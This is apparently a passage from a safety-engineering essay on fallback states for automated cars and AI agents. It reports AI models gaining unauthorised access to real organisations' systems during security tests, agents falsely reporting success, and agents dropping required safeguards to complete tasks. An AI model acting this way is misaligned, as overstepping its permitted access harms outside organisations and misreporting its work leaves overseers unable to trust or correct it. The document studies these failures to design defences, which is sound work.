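An agent can also miss the need to fall back by mistaking a failed step for a successful one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports false-success rates of 13 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. A false success is a case where an agent announces that it has finished but the system's records show otherwise. In one set of tests, the rate was 3 per cent where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44 to 52 per cent where none could. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of success.

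### Models that discounted the evidence

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated.

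In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence in a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the run individually to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence when shown it separately, but rarely did so during the task.

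Recognising that its surroundings might be real didn't stop the model either. The researchers reran it from a point just before a harmful step, with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model wrote that they might be real in 88 per cent of the reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it took the step about as often as before. It held back only when it was told unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet.

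Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked for a short time. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had done one more turn of work since the reminder, and in 40 per cent when it had done three. In the York grid, this counts as recognising the boundary for too short a time.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, because of an authority gap. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. An instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

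The conditions were unusual, because the models had orders to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that it wasn't real, so these figures don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary work.

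### Which triggers a developer can argue for

An Anthropic experiment compared two triggers for fallback in the same model. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it and ended up on the real internet. Researchers reran the episode after telling the model that it could end the task with a set command, without penalty, if a failure in its environment made the task impossible. The model used the command within four turns in every rerun that started when the target disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40 per cent of those that started later, when it was working out whether its surroundings were real.

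Anyone can check whether a target has gone, but this model had to judge whether the internet was real, and it had a task to finish. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their models got both halves of a pair right 67 per cent of the time when the agent lacked a tool it needed, and 28 per cent of the time when it had to notice that two pieces of evidence conflicted.

A developer can therefore make a reasonable case today for explicit, checkable triggers: a required field is empty, a tool has failed, a record matches none of the listed formats, or the next action is on a list that needs approval. Ordinary software can often check for these before the agent acts. The developer can then run thousands of records with known faults through the check, count the ones it misses, and record the result in the safety case as d for that kind of demand. The exit must also work when the agent tries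 to use it. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside organisation's system.

There is no comparable case yet for a fallback triggered by the agent's own doubt. Instructions to quit when unsure are probably worth including, since they are easy to add and helped most of the models that Bonagiri and colleagues tested. But how often an agent acts on its doubts varies with the model, the wording and how far into a task it is, so a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence for the rate in another.

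Developers can sometimes replace a question of judgement with one that software can check. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. With a list of permitted addresses, the models would have needed only to check whether a system was on the list, rather than work out whether it was real. Anthropic thought in July that clearer instructions would probably have kept its models off the internet. The reminders that stopped working within three turns suggest that software outside the agent should also enforce the list, because it can refuse a connection whatever the agent has concluded.

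## Showing that the fallback state is safe enough

Even if the car notices in time that it needs its fallback and stops, its makers still have to show that it is safe enough where it has stopped. "Stopped" and "safe" are easy to confuse, and official definitions don't always help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash", but the entry just before it treats the same state as a "safe condition".

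Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, using definitions from Stolte and colleagues. A vehicle in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, while a vehicle in a minimal risk condition may pose more risk than anyone has agreed to accept.

Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated one of the simplest ways to stop, in which a remotely driven car loses its radio link on a city road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe on their assumptions. It is still attractive because it needs little more than working brakes.

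### Adding up the risk of a stop

Stopping a car carries risk both on the way to the stopping place and while the car stands there. BSI, the British standards body, advises manufacturers to weigh these risks together, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres*. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite a 2021 workshop paper by Gyllenhammar and others for a similar test, which considers how often the car has to stop, how risky its stopped position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

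The harm formula already counts how often the car falls back. The other quantities go into r, the chance of harm during one fallback. If a is the chance of harm on the way to the stopping place, b the chance of harm for each minute the car stands there, and T the number of minutes, then for small risks:

r = a + bT

The values below are again illustrative, for a motorway.

| Stopping place | a | b, per minute | r after 2 minutes | r after 40 minutes |
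|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0041 |
| On the hard shoulder | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.00062 | 0.001 |

Stopping in the lane is safer for a very short stop, because the car doesn't have to cross other traffic. After about five and a half minutes the shoulder is safer, and by 40 minutes it is about four times safer. If a fault in the steering makes the crossing ten times as dangerous, the shoulder would be safer only for stops of over an hour.

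A manufacturer cannot say how safe a stopping place is without also saying how long its cars will stand there. This time, T, depends on recovery crews and remote staff, who are not part of the car. A safety case therefore needs recovery times as well as accident figures for hard shoulders.

### Ladders of end states

No single stopping place suits every fault, so engineers rank several. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because it can lose its abilities in many different ways. Kröger and Brettin report that engineers rank these conditions by how restrictive they are.

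The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) ranks fallback behaviours from finishing the trip at a lower speed, through parking, down to stopping in the vehicle's path. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a ranking from stopping in place up to reaching a parking lot or a hospital entrance, the last presumably for a passenger who has fallen ill. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in lane.

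For a car on a motorway, a ladder might look like this:

| End state | What must still work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the trip more slowly | Almost everything, with sensors good enough for the lower speed | Another fault on the way, or faster traffic running into it |
| Leaves the motorway and parks | Steering, brakes and all-round sensing for several minutes | The fault gets worse before the car arrives |
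| Stops on the hard shoulder | Steering, brakes and a view of the next lane for ten or twenty seconds | A driver drifts onto the shoulder |
| Stops in its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to follow the lane | A driver behind fails to stop |
| Brakes in a straight line | Brakes | As above, and the car may leave its lane on a bend |

The car should use the best fallback mode that it can still reach safely, so its software has to know which of its abilities remain. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, links each degraded mode to a list of subsystems that must still work. A car with ten subsystems, each of which either works or doesn't, has 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to argue for separately. With a list for each mode, the makers can argue once that the mode is safe whenever everything on its list works,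 and then show that the car checks the list correctly.

The right fallback state also depends on where the vehicle is. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway goes to the shoulder, whereas a shuttle with a damaged lidar halts at once. An immediate halt is probably fine for a shuttle at walking pace, but it would be close to the worst choice for a car with a cracked lidar on a highway.

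Kröger and Brettin point to two earlier proposals for justifying a fallback in which the car finishes its trip in a reduced mode instead of stopping. One lets a degraded car continue within a restricted version of its operating domain. The other defines very small domains for unusual conditions, such as one that limits the car to lower speeds in freezing weather. Under either proposal, the makers have to argue that the car is safe inside the smaller domain, much as they did for the full one, and the car needs a further fallback in case it leaves that domain too.

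### Roads where no stop is acceptable

Sometimes even the best available fallback state is too dangerous. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that comes to a construction site it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who starts to guide it through. Halfway through, the connection fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own software is outside its operating domain, so neither can be relied on to stop the car properly. It might hit a construction worker, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind.

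Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove that the radio link is reliable. They propose instead to limit the vehicle's operating domain to places where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition, using a system built solely for that purpose. The makers then have to prove only that losing the link is tolerable.

Kröger and Brettin reach a similar view from a different starting point. If a car's fallback would leave it in an unacceptable state, perhaps it should not drive there, even if it can drive there well. A long motorway tunnel with no shoulder could fail this test. A robotaxi company that applied the rule strictly might have to avoid many bridges and narrow streets. But the claim that a car can stop anywhere is weak unless stopping there is safe, and a manufacturer can check every stretch of a fixed route for a suitable stopping place before sending a car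 along it.

### What the UN rules accept

The 2026 UN rules set out when a vehicle has to reach a mitigated risk condition, their name for a minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules do not specify how the vehicle should get there or what the end state should be. The document summarises a proposal to fill this gap with guidance. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and could also switch on its hazard lights. The examples of end states are stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The appropriate one would depend on the situation and on what the system can do.

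Finishing the trip slowly is not among the examples, and under this wording it couldn't count as an end state until the car had arrived and parked. The examples also aren't ranked. A manufacturer could cite "in lane", but it would still have to show, under the general requirement, that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

The drafters know this is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a group of experts recommended in April 2026 leaving out an explanation of end states, because two classes of vehicle might handle the fallback differently and the drafting group had not fully explored how. The later proposal drops one paragraph for that reason and keeps the rest. The engineering body SAE also pointed out that month that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that stops just past a blind bend could therefore count as having completed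 its fallback, and the manufacturer would not have to report it as a failure.

The European Commission's regulation allows for the possibility that the car first stops in a bad place. An operator on board can then ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever still works. A remote operator can do the same if it is safe.

### Three bad stops in San Francisco

Moving to a safer place can itself be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres underneath the car.

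On the ladder above, the side of the road ranks higher than a lane, and the software would usually have been right to choose it. But the ranking assumes that the way there is clear. With a person under the car, the variable a in the formula was close to 1, and staying put was the only acceptable choice. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", even if it ends well. A manufacturer that ranks its end states therefore needs evidence for the conditions under which the ranking holds, and the ranking should probably be suspended after a collision until somebody has checked the scene.

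In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm first. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and cars stood at junctions and blocked traffic.

It happened again in July 2026, for a different reason. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars sat in a traffic jam after the Fourth of July fireworks until their batteries apparently ran out and they stopped in the road. Some stood in junctions full of pedestrians. Waymo's employees and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and move them.

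A car with a flat battery no longer has the power to reach any of the better stopping places. The fallback has to start while the car still has enough charge to drive to a parking space, which in a traffic jam could be long before the battery runs out. The trigger formula from the rain example works here too, with battery charge in place of rain, except that nobody could say how many minutes the car would need.

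### When the whole fleet stops

One Waymo car stopped at a dark traffic light is a nuisance that other drivers can go round, but dozens of them can close a district. A single stopped car is fairly safe because traffic still flows past it, the shoulder is empty, and a recovery crew is free. These conditions can all fail when many cars stop together.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each with one demand every 1,000 hours, and five recovery crews that take 30 minutes to clear a car. On average the fleet has one demand an hour. If the demands are spread out, each car waits half an hour. If 100 demands instead come at the same moment once every 100 hours, the average rate is still one an hour, but the last car waits ten hours and the average wait is a little over five. For cars stopped in lane, with the illustrative motorway values, this clustering alone raises r from about 0.003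 to about 0.03.

The real effect could be smaller or larger. Traffic in a jam is slow, so serious collisions are less likely than on an open motorway. But crews have to get through the same jam, and the person harmed may be a patient in an ambulance three streets away, who wouldn't be counted in crash statistics for stopped cars.

Kröger and Brettin, who confine their analysis to private cars, note that the shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. A fleet operator therefore has to show that the end state remains safe enough when the largest plausible number of its vehicles enter it together. To support this claim, it could simulate a city-wide power cut or limit how many cars may be in one district. Waymo would also have to count the demands on its remote staff, since a fallback that waits for a person works less well as that person's queue grows.

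### What agents cannot take back

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give robots a sequence of fallbacks that starts with stopping, whereas a car's ends with it. When no planned action passes the safety check, the robot stops. If that isn't enough, it reverses to the last position from which it had an acceptable move, then looks for a new plan, and finally calls a human. Stopping can come first because the makers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. Zhong and colleagues also want makers to publish how often the robot reaches each step, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful.

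A natural order for a frontier AI agent seems to be to pause, undo, try another way, and then ask. This works only if pausing is harmless and the agent can reverse what it has done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on the second condition. It analyses 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and finds that 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

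Even a small share of irreversible calls can matter, because agents make many calls per task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of making at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly edit files that somebody can restore, while an agent that handles customer service may send emails all day.

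The figure has other weaknesses. Claude did the classifying, and it judged each call alone because Anthropic could not link calls into whole tasks. But steps that are reversible individually can be irreversible together. Our record-moving agent can copy a customer's details, delete the original and clear out an old backup, and each step might look recoverable on its own. The data also come only from late 2025 and early 2026, and from one company's models. They give a developer a rough idea of how common the problem is, but the developer still needs to check each of the agent's own tools.

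### Stopping halfway

When an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, the stop is safe only if the records and the agent's place in the list are saved, nobody is using the half-moved data, and the situation doesn't get worse with time.

The shop breaks the last two. Suppose it takes two orders a minute and still writes them all to the old database. Half of the orders belong to customers whose records have already moved, so one order a minute goes to the wrong place. If the agent stops at midnight and somebody finds it at eight in the morning, 480 orders will be misplaced. This total is again bT, but b is now the rate of misplaced orders instead of collisions, and it is quite high.

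The trouble here lies in how the job was set up, so a better way of stopping wouldn't help much. If the company had told the agent to build the new database as a separate copy, leave the shop on the old one, and switch over in a single step at the end, the agent could have stopped at any point before the switch without affecting customers. Somebody would have had to add the night's orders to the copy, but nothing would have been lost. Brettin and colleagues would keep cars off roads where they can't stop acceptably, and a developer can similarly give an agent only work that it can leave unfinished. For steps that it can't leave unfinished, such as the final switch, the agent should check everything it needs before it starts.

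### Read-only mode

Taking away an agent's permission to change anything looks like a very safe fallback. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) uses read-only access as a standing restriction on its example agent, which helps doctors with diagnosis and can retrieve and analyse patient records but can't alter them or issue prescriptions. A read-only fallback is also easy to argue for, because the database enforces the restriction without relying on the model's judgement.

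Read-only access can still allow harm, though. The main risk that Khan and colleagues list for the agent's access to records is that it leaks patients' details in its summaries, which read-only access doesn't prevent. They add other limits, such as access keys that open only data with the identities removed, and a sandbox that blocks network calls to anything except approved medical databases. An agent with read-only access to a database can also still act through any messages it is able to send, for example by telling a colleague that the migration has finished.

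Read-only mode also causes a problem if the agent has already started to change things, because without write access it can neither finish the work nor undo it. The company is left with the half-moved records, though the agent can still describe them accurately. Read-only mode is therefore safe before the first change or after the last one, but in between it is only as safe as stopping. If the developers want to use it mid-task, some other software has to keep permission to clean up.

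### Undoing completed steps

Of these fallbacks, only undoing the work can put the company back where it started if it succeeds. The strength of the argument for it depends on the method.

Databases have a strong fallback built in, called a transaction. Changes stay provisional until the software confirms them all together, and the database discards them if anything goes wrong first. Other users never see a half-finished state. Developers can test this thoroughly by interrupting the work at every step and comparing the database before and after. But a transaction covers only the database, and keeping one open for hours tends to block other users, so it suits small batches better than 40,000 records at once.

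Restoring a saved copy covers more, but it can also erase changes that other people made. If the agent saved the copy at ten o'clock and the shop took 300 orders before the agent gave up, restoring the copy wipes out those orders along with the agent's mistakes. The developers have to show that nobody else has changed the data since the copy was saved, or that they can replay whatever others did. They also have to show that the copy works, which means restoring it once.

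Where an action can't be directly reversed, the agent can sometimes compensate by refunding a charge or sending a correction, but this doesn't undo the original action. If the forgotten script has emailed 20,000 customers, sending each of them an apology doubles the number of unwanted emails. Compensating also means taking new actions after the agent has already got something wrong, much as the Cruise car did when it pulled over.

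I think the most useful evidence for a safety case would be a list of every tool the agent can call. For each tool, the list would state how to reverse its effects, how long reversal remains possible, and who might have relied on the result by then.

### Passing the work to a weaker model

Anthropic used this fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Small automated systems called classifiers check each request, and if one detects, say, dangerous biology, a weaker model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the software re-runs the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows the user a notice, and labels the answer with that model's name.

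The safety claim here is that the weaker model can't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic could trigger the fallback very often because a needless one usually only gives the user a somewhat worse answer. In the harm formula, n was small, so f could be large. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were innocent, and that an update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. But n was larger for professional biologists, who couldn't really use the model for their work.

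It is harder to show that the switch is safe when an agent is in the middle of a task. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a line in a customer's record could trigger the switch, and they can block a response after the model has started it. The weaker model then takes over with only some of the records moved. Having the conversation helps, but the developers need to show that the weaker model can finish or undo what the stronger model began. A model chosen because it knows less about viruses may also be worse at databases. The developers could test this by forcing the switch at many points in the job and checking the records afterwards.

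Some customers won't get a second model. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Companies that build their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, the blocked model only returns a reason for stopping, so their actual fallback is to stop partway, even if they expect a second model to take over.

People also need to know that the system has switched to its fallback. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic covertly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research at launch, but soon withdrew the policy. Willison (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise to make the safeguards visible. Without a notice, researchers may build on the model's poor work when they could have checked it or sought help elsewhere.

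Many agents can also fall back at the same time. Thousands of companies may run the same model behind the same classifiers, so one faulty update could stop or downgrade their agents within the same hour. An engineer may have time to repair one half-finished migration but not fifty, and there may not be enough computing capacity for the weaker model to take over everyone's work at once. Testing the fallback on one agent at a time won't reveal these problems.

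## Handing over and recovering without losing protection

Many fallbacks end by handing control to a person rather than by parking a vehicle. For example, a ship's crew takes the helm, or an engineer answers an agent's question. The system has to stay safe during the handover, which is a separate claim in the York argument.

### Four states and the changes between them

To support that claim, Hawkins and colleagues ask makers to draw a model with four states. The system is either inside or outside its operating domain, and it is either working autonomously or not. The makers have to find out what could make each of the twelve possible changes between states unsafe. The table shows the main changes for the ship that needs its crew in narrow channels.

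| Change | On the ship | Assessment in the York guide |
|---|---|---|
| The software keeps control as the system leaves its domain | It steers on into a channel that is too narrow | Riskier, and should not last |
| The software hands over before or at the boundary | The crew takes the helm as the channel narrows | Safe if the person takes control in time |
| The software hands over after leaving the domain | The crew takes the helm in the narrows | Should be safe, and ends a high-risk situation |
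| The software returns to its domain by itself | It steers back into the wide channel | Lowers the risk, but makers must verify the manoeuvre if they rely on it |
| The software takes control inside its domain | It resumes once the channel widens | Normal |
| The software takes control outside its domain | It switches itself on in the narrows | Should never happen |

The ship's software can keep control too long, or it can hand over in a wide channel when nobody on the bridge is ready. If the channel's width keeps varying, the software may have to hand over repeatedly, and it could make either mistake each time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the ship could sometimes avoid the problem by taking a route with wider channels.

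At 10 knots, a ship covers about 300 metres a minute. If the crew needs five minutes to get ready, the software must alert them 1.5 km before the narrows. Where the wide stretches are only a couple of kilometres long, keeping the crew at the helm throughout is probably safer.

Hawkins and colleagues are a little too lenient about handovers outside the domain. They make a handover from inside the domain conditional on the person taking control in time, but set no such condition once the system has left. If a ship's domain excludes narrow channels, for example, a crew that takes the helm in one has less time and room than a crew that takes it beforehand. The model also has no state for the handover itself, when the software is giving up control and the person doesn't yet fully have it.

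### The person who takes over

That in-between period can be long. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver has taken around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 110 km/h, the car travels about a kilometre in that time. The driver may take the wheel quickly, but then has to work out what the traffic is doing and why the automated system stopped driving.

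Asking the driver first also delays the car's own fallback. If the car in the rain example gives the driver 35 seconds to take over before it starts its 40-second pull-over, it needs 75 seconds, and its trigger falls from 13 mm of rain an hour to 9.5 (20 − 3 − 0.1 × 75). With this lower trigger, the car will often ask for help when the rain would never have reached the limit.

A safety case also needs to cover slow drivers, and a single round figure like 35 seconds doesn't show how slow they might be. The European Commission's April proposal on fallback tests doesn't help, since it also drops references to user numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

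A driver who watched the car all the time could be ready sooner, but people are bad at this because monitoring is dull. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people monitoring an autonomous system will often miss the moment to step in. A remote operator also has the problem of getting the necessary information in time.

Drivers' skills also fade as the software improves, because they take over less often and get less practice. The handovers that remain tend to come in difficult or unusual conditions. Commercial pilots keep up their skills and certification, but Hawkins and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the same of people in many other jobs with autonomous equipment. Improving the software may therefore make the human fallback worse, and takeover times measured on drivers with recent practice would not show this.

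People can also take over when they shouldn't. If a car slows down for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen, the driver may think the software has malfunctioned and press the accelerator. Drivers can also take over without realising it. If a driver rests a hand on the wheel and the car treats this as a takeover, nobody may steer for a few seconds because the driver thinks the car is still in control.

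### When the driver does not respond

The 2026 UN rules distinguish between systems that need a fallback user (a person who must take over on request) and systems designed to work without one. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

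An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as MarkLines reproduces it, already required the car to be able to stop if the driver did not respond appropriately. When the car signalled the driver to take over, it had to switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. The driver could override the system at any time, which is sensible but means the driver could also override it by mistake.

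So a manufacturer cannot rely on the driver alone in its safety argument. It needs a good argument for the handover and another for what the car does if the handover fails, when the car has less time to act than if it had not tried to hand over control.

The drafters are still working on the details. GlobalAutoRegs summarises changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October 2026. If the driver isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to end the handover, carry out its fallback, and promptly tell the driver that it had done so and why. If the driver had asked to take over, the car could keep driving itself instead. If there is too little time for a handover, the car would go straight to its fallback.

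The same group wants to change what counts as being engaged. The existing text requires the driver to touch the steering wheel. Under the proposal, the driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls, be looking at the areas that matter for driving, and have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. This is a better test because a driver can touch the steering wheel while half asleep.

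The car would also give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take some of it back if the vehicle started to behave unsafely. This reduces the risk that nobody is steering during the handover. But the driver and the software may both steer for a time, so the makers would need to test what happens when the two sets of steering inputs conflict.

In the same month, a British paper on remote staff suggested that the drafters consider new requirements for how a vehicle performs when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. Waymo's cars were in roughly this position at San Francisco's dark traffic lights.

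### Asking a person to approve an agent's next step

An AI agent that asks for help usually keeps the work and hands over only a decision. That makes the person's job easier in some ways, because they don't have to adjust to steering a car in 35 seconds. But a click on an "approve" button, a bit like a hand on the steering wheel, shows that someone is there and not much about whether they have understood the situation.

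Suppose the agent moving customer records finds 4,000 with dates such as 03/04/2025, which could mean March 4 or April 3. If it asks the engineer only whether to continue with the migration, the engineer doesn't have enough information to decide. A useful request would include the number of records, a few examples, and the agent's proposed reading of the dates. It would also say what the agent has already moved and whether the change could be reversed later. Software outside the agent should supply as much of this as possible, for instance by counting the affected records and displaying the exact command, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

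Requests also have to be rare enough for people to read them. If a check stops the agent needlessly ten times for each time it stops it for good reason, an engineer who approves everything unread will be right ten times out of eleven. Developers can measure how often people approve requests they shouldn't by mixing requests that a careful person would reject into a test system and counting how many of them are approved. They should repeat the test after people have used the agent for some months, since people are probably most attentive in their first week with it.

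How long the agent can wait depends on how the developers set up the job. An agent that is building a separate copy of the database can wait all night, but if the shop is still using the half-moved records, it misplaces another order every minute. If the company can repair at most 30 misplaced orders by hand and undoing the migration takes ten minutes, the agent can wait 20 minutes for an answer before it has to start undoing the migration.

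If nobody answers in that time, the agent's software shouldn't treat silence as approval. The October proposals for cars are a good model. Under them, the system ends the request, starts a fallback that needs no human action, and tells the person what happened. Ending the request prevents a late approval from taking effect after conditions have changed. For example, an engineer might wake at six and approve a change that the agent proposed at midnight, although the database has since gone back to its old state.

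Mistaken overrides happen with agents as well. An engineer who sees the shop freeze during the final switch between databases may kill the agent a minute before it would have finished. The request or status page should therefore make clear which steps nobody should interrupt.

It must also be clear who is in control. An engineer who receives a request may start repairing records by hand while the agent can still write to them. Or the engineer may pause the agent, and a scheduled job may restart it an hour later. In the York model, this is software taking control outside its domain, which should never happen. The simplest protection is to let only the agent or the engineer write to the database at any one time, and to let only the engineer return write permission to the agent.

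### Agents that find another way

An agent that meets an obstacle often looks for another way to finish its task without asking anyone. This is useful when a tool breaks, but the new route may leave out a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported how often this happened with seven language models and twelve types of task.

The tasks involved changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each required the agent to take a protective step, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or validating its access before running a query. The researchers ran the tasks with no faults, with random faults, and with faults in the protective step. They checked whether the protection had held by examining the files, uploads and queries rather than relying on the agents' reports.

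The agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the protective step failed, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Part of this gap comes from differences in how often the agents ran into a fault at all, so an agent isn't necessarily four or five times as careless when a safeguard breaks. When the protective step failed, the rate also varied with the task, from about 10 per cent for file changes to 22 per cent for database queries.

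In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed the task. A company that checked only whether the file had arrived would count these runs as successes. A safety case therefore needs a separate count of tasks the agent completed with the protection in place.

Even when no fault occurred, the agents worked without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but in the 36 runs where the protective step was due to fail, it skipped the protection from the outset in 25 and never completed the task with the protection in place. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36. Several of the models are small or fairly old, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use.

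Clearer error messages made little difference in a follow-up by Ma and colleagues with four models. The researchers varied whether the agent learned that the protective step had failed, was incomplete or had an unknown status, and agents dropped the protection after the fault in 30 to 34 per cent of runs. Digitally signed evidence of whether the protection was in place helped DeepSeek Flash but not GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents went ahead with unprotected operations after a tool returned a valid negative result.

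Repeated failures made some models more likely to drop the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when the researchers allowed for one failure, and in 20 of 36 when they allowed for three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Every agent that dropped the protection in the follow-up did so in a new response after learning of the failure, so none had simply queued the risky action in advance. Like the Claude models that kept going after noticing signs of a real network, these agents had the relevant information and still took the risky action.

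### Attaching the condition to the effect

An instruction such as "scan the file, then upload it" fails to protect the upload if the agent switches to a different upload tool and skips the scan. Ma and colleagues propose attaching the condition to the upload itself, so that no tool may upload a file unless its current contents have been scanned and somebody has authorised its destination.

The ARGUS software keeps these conditions outside the agent. If the scan fails, the condition remains unmet, and the agent can't remove it by making a new plan. An existing authorisation still counts, so the agent doesn't have to start again. But each piece of evidence applies only to a particular file with particular contents, so if the agent edits the file after the scan, the file needs another scan.

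The agent can also submit a new plan for ARGUS to try out without touching the real data. A plan to copy a file and then change it passes, because the copy preserves the original. The same steps in reverse order fail, even though they also leave a backup. ARGUS then checks the conditions again just before each real action, in case something has changed since the trial.

Ma and colleagues tested this in another 864 runs with four models. The agents lost the protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it. A working gate should prevent every such loss, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result mainly confirms that they built the gate correctly for these tasks.

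The effect on task completion is more informative. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also gave it guidance on how to recover. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The trial runs probably contributed little, since ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment. A developer who adds a gate should therefore also make sure its refusals help the system recover.

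Permission can also expire or change between the plan and the action. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 such cases. A version of ARGUS that relied on the permission from the start of the session let every action through, while a version that checked again at the moment of action stopped them all. In a payment example, changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, although the new fee was still within the permitted limit. An engineer's approval of an agent's request should likewise cover one specific change to one set of records, and lapse if either changes.

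For the agent moving customer records, the condition might be that nothing deletes an old record until the new database contains a matching one. The developer can then defend one gate without predicting every route the agent might try. According to Ma and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if every sensitive operation passes through the gate, the conditions are correct, and nothing can change between the check and the action. Tests and code reviews can produce decent evidence for all three. But somebody also has to think of the condition, and a gate on deletions would do nothing about the forgotten email script.

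## Claims that enough situations have been covered

A fallback that passes every test can still fail in a situation that nobody tested. A safety case therefore needs to claim that the tests covered enough situations, and an assessor has to find out how the manufacturer defined the situations it counted. A company could truthfully say that it had tested its car's fallback on every kind of road in the operating domain without ever having tested it with a failed lidar.

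### What a coverage claim counts

The table shows four things that the makers of the motorway car could count.

| What the makers count | Examples | What complete coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the operating domain | Rain, darkness, tunnels | How other vehicles behave |
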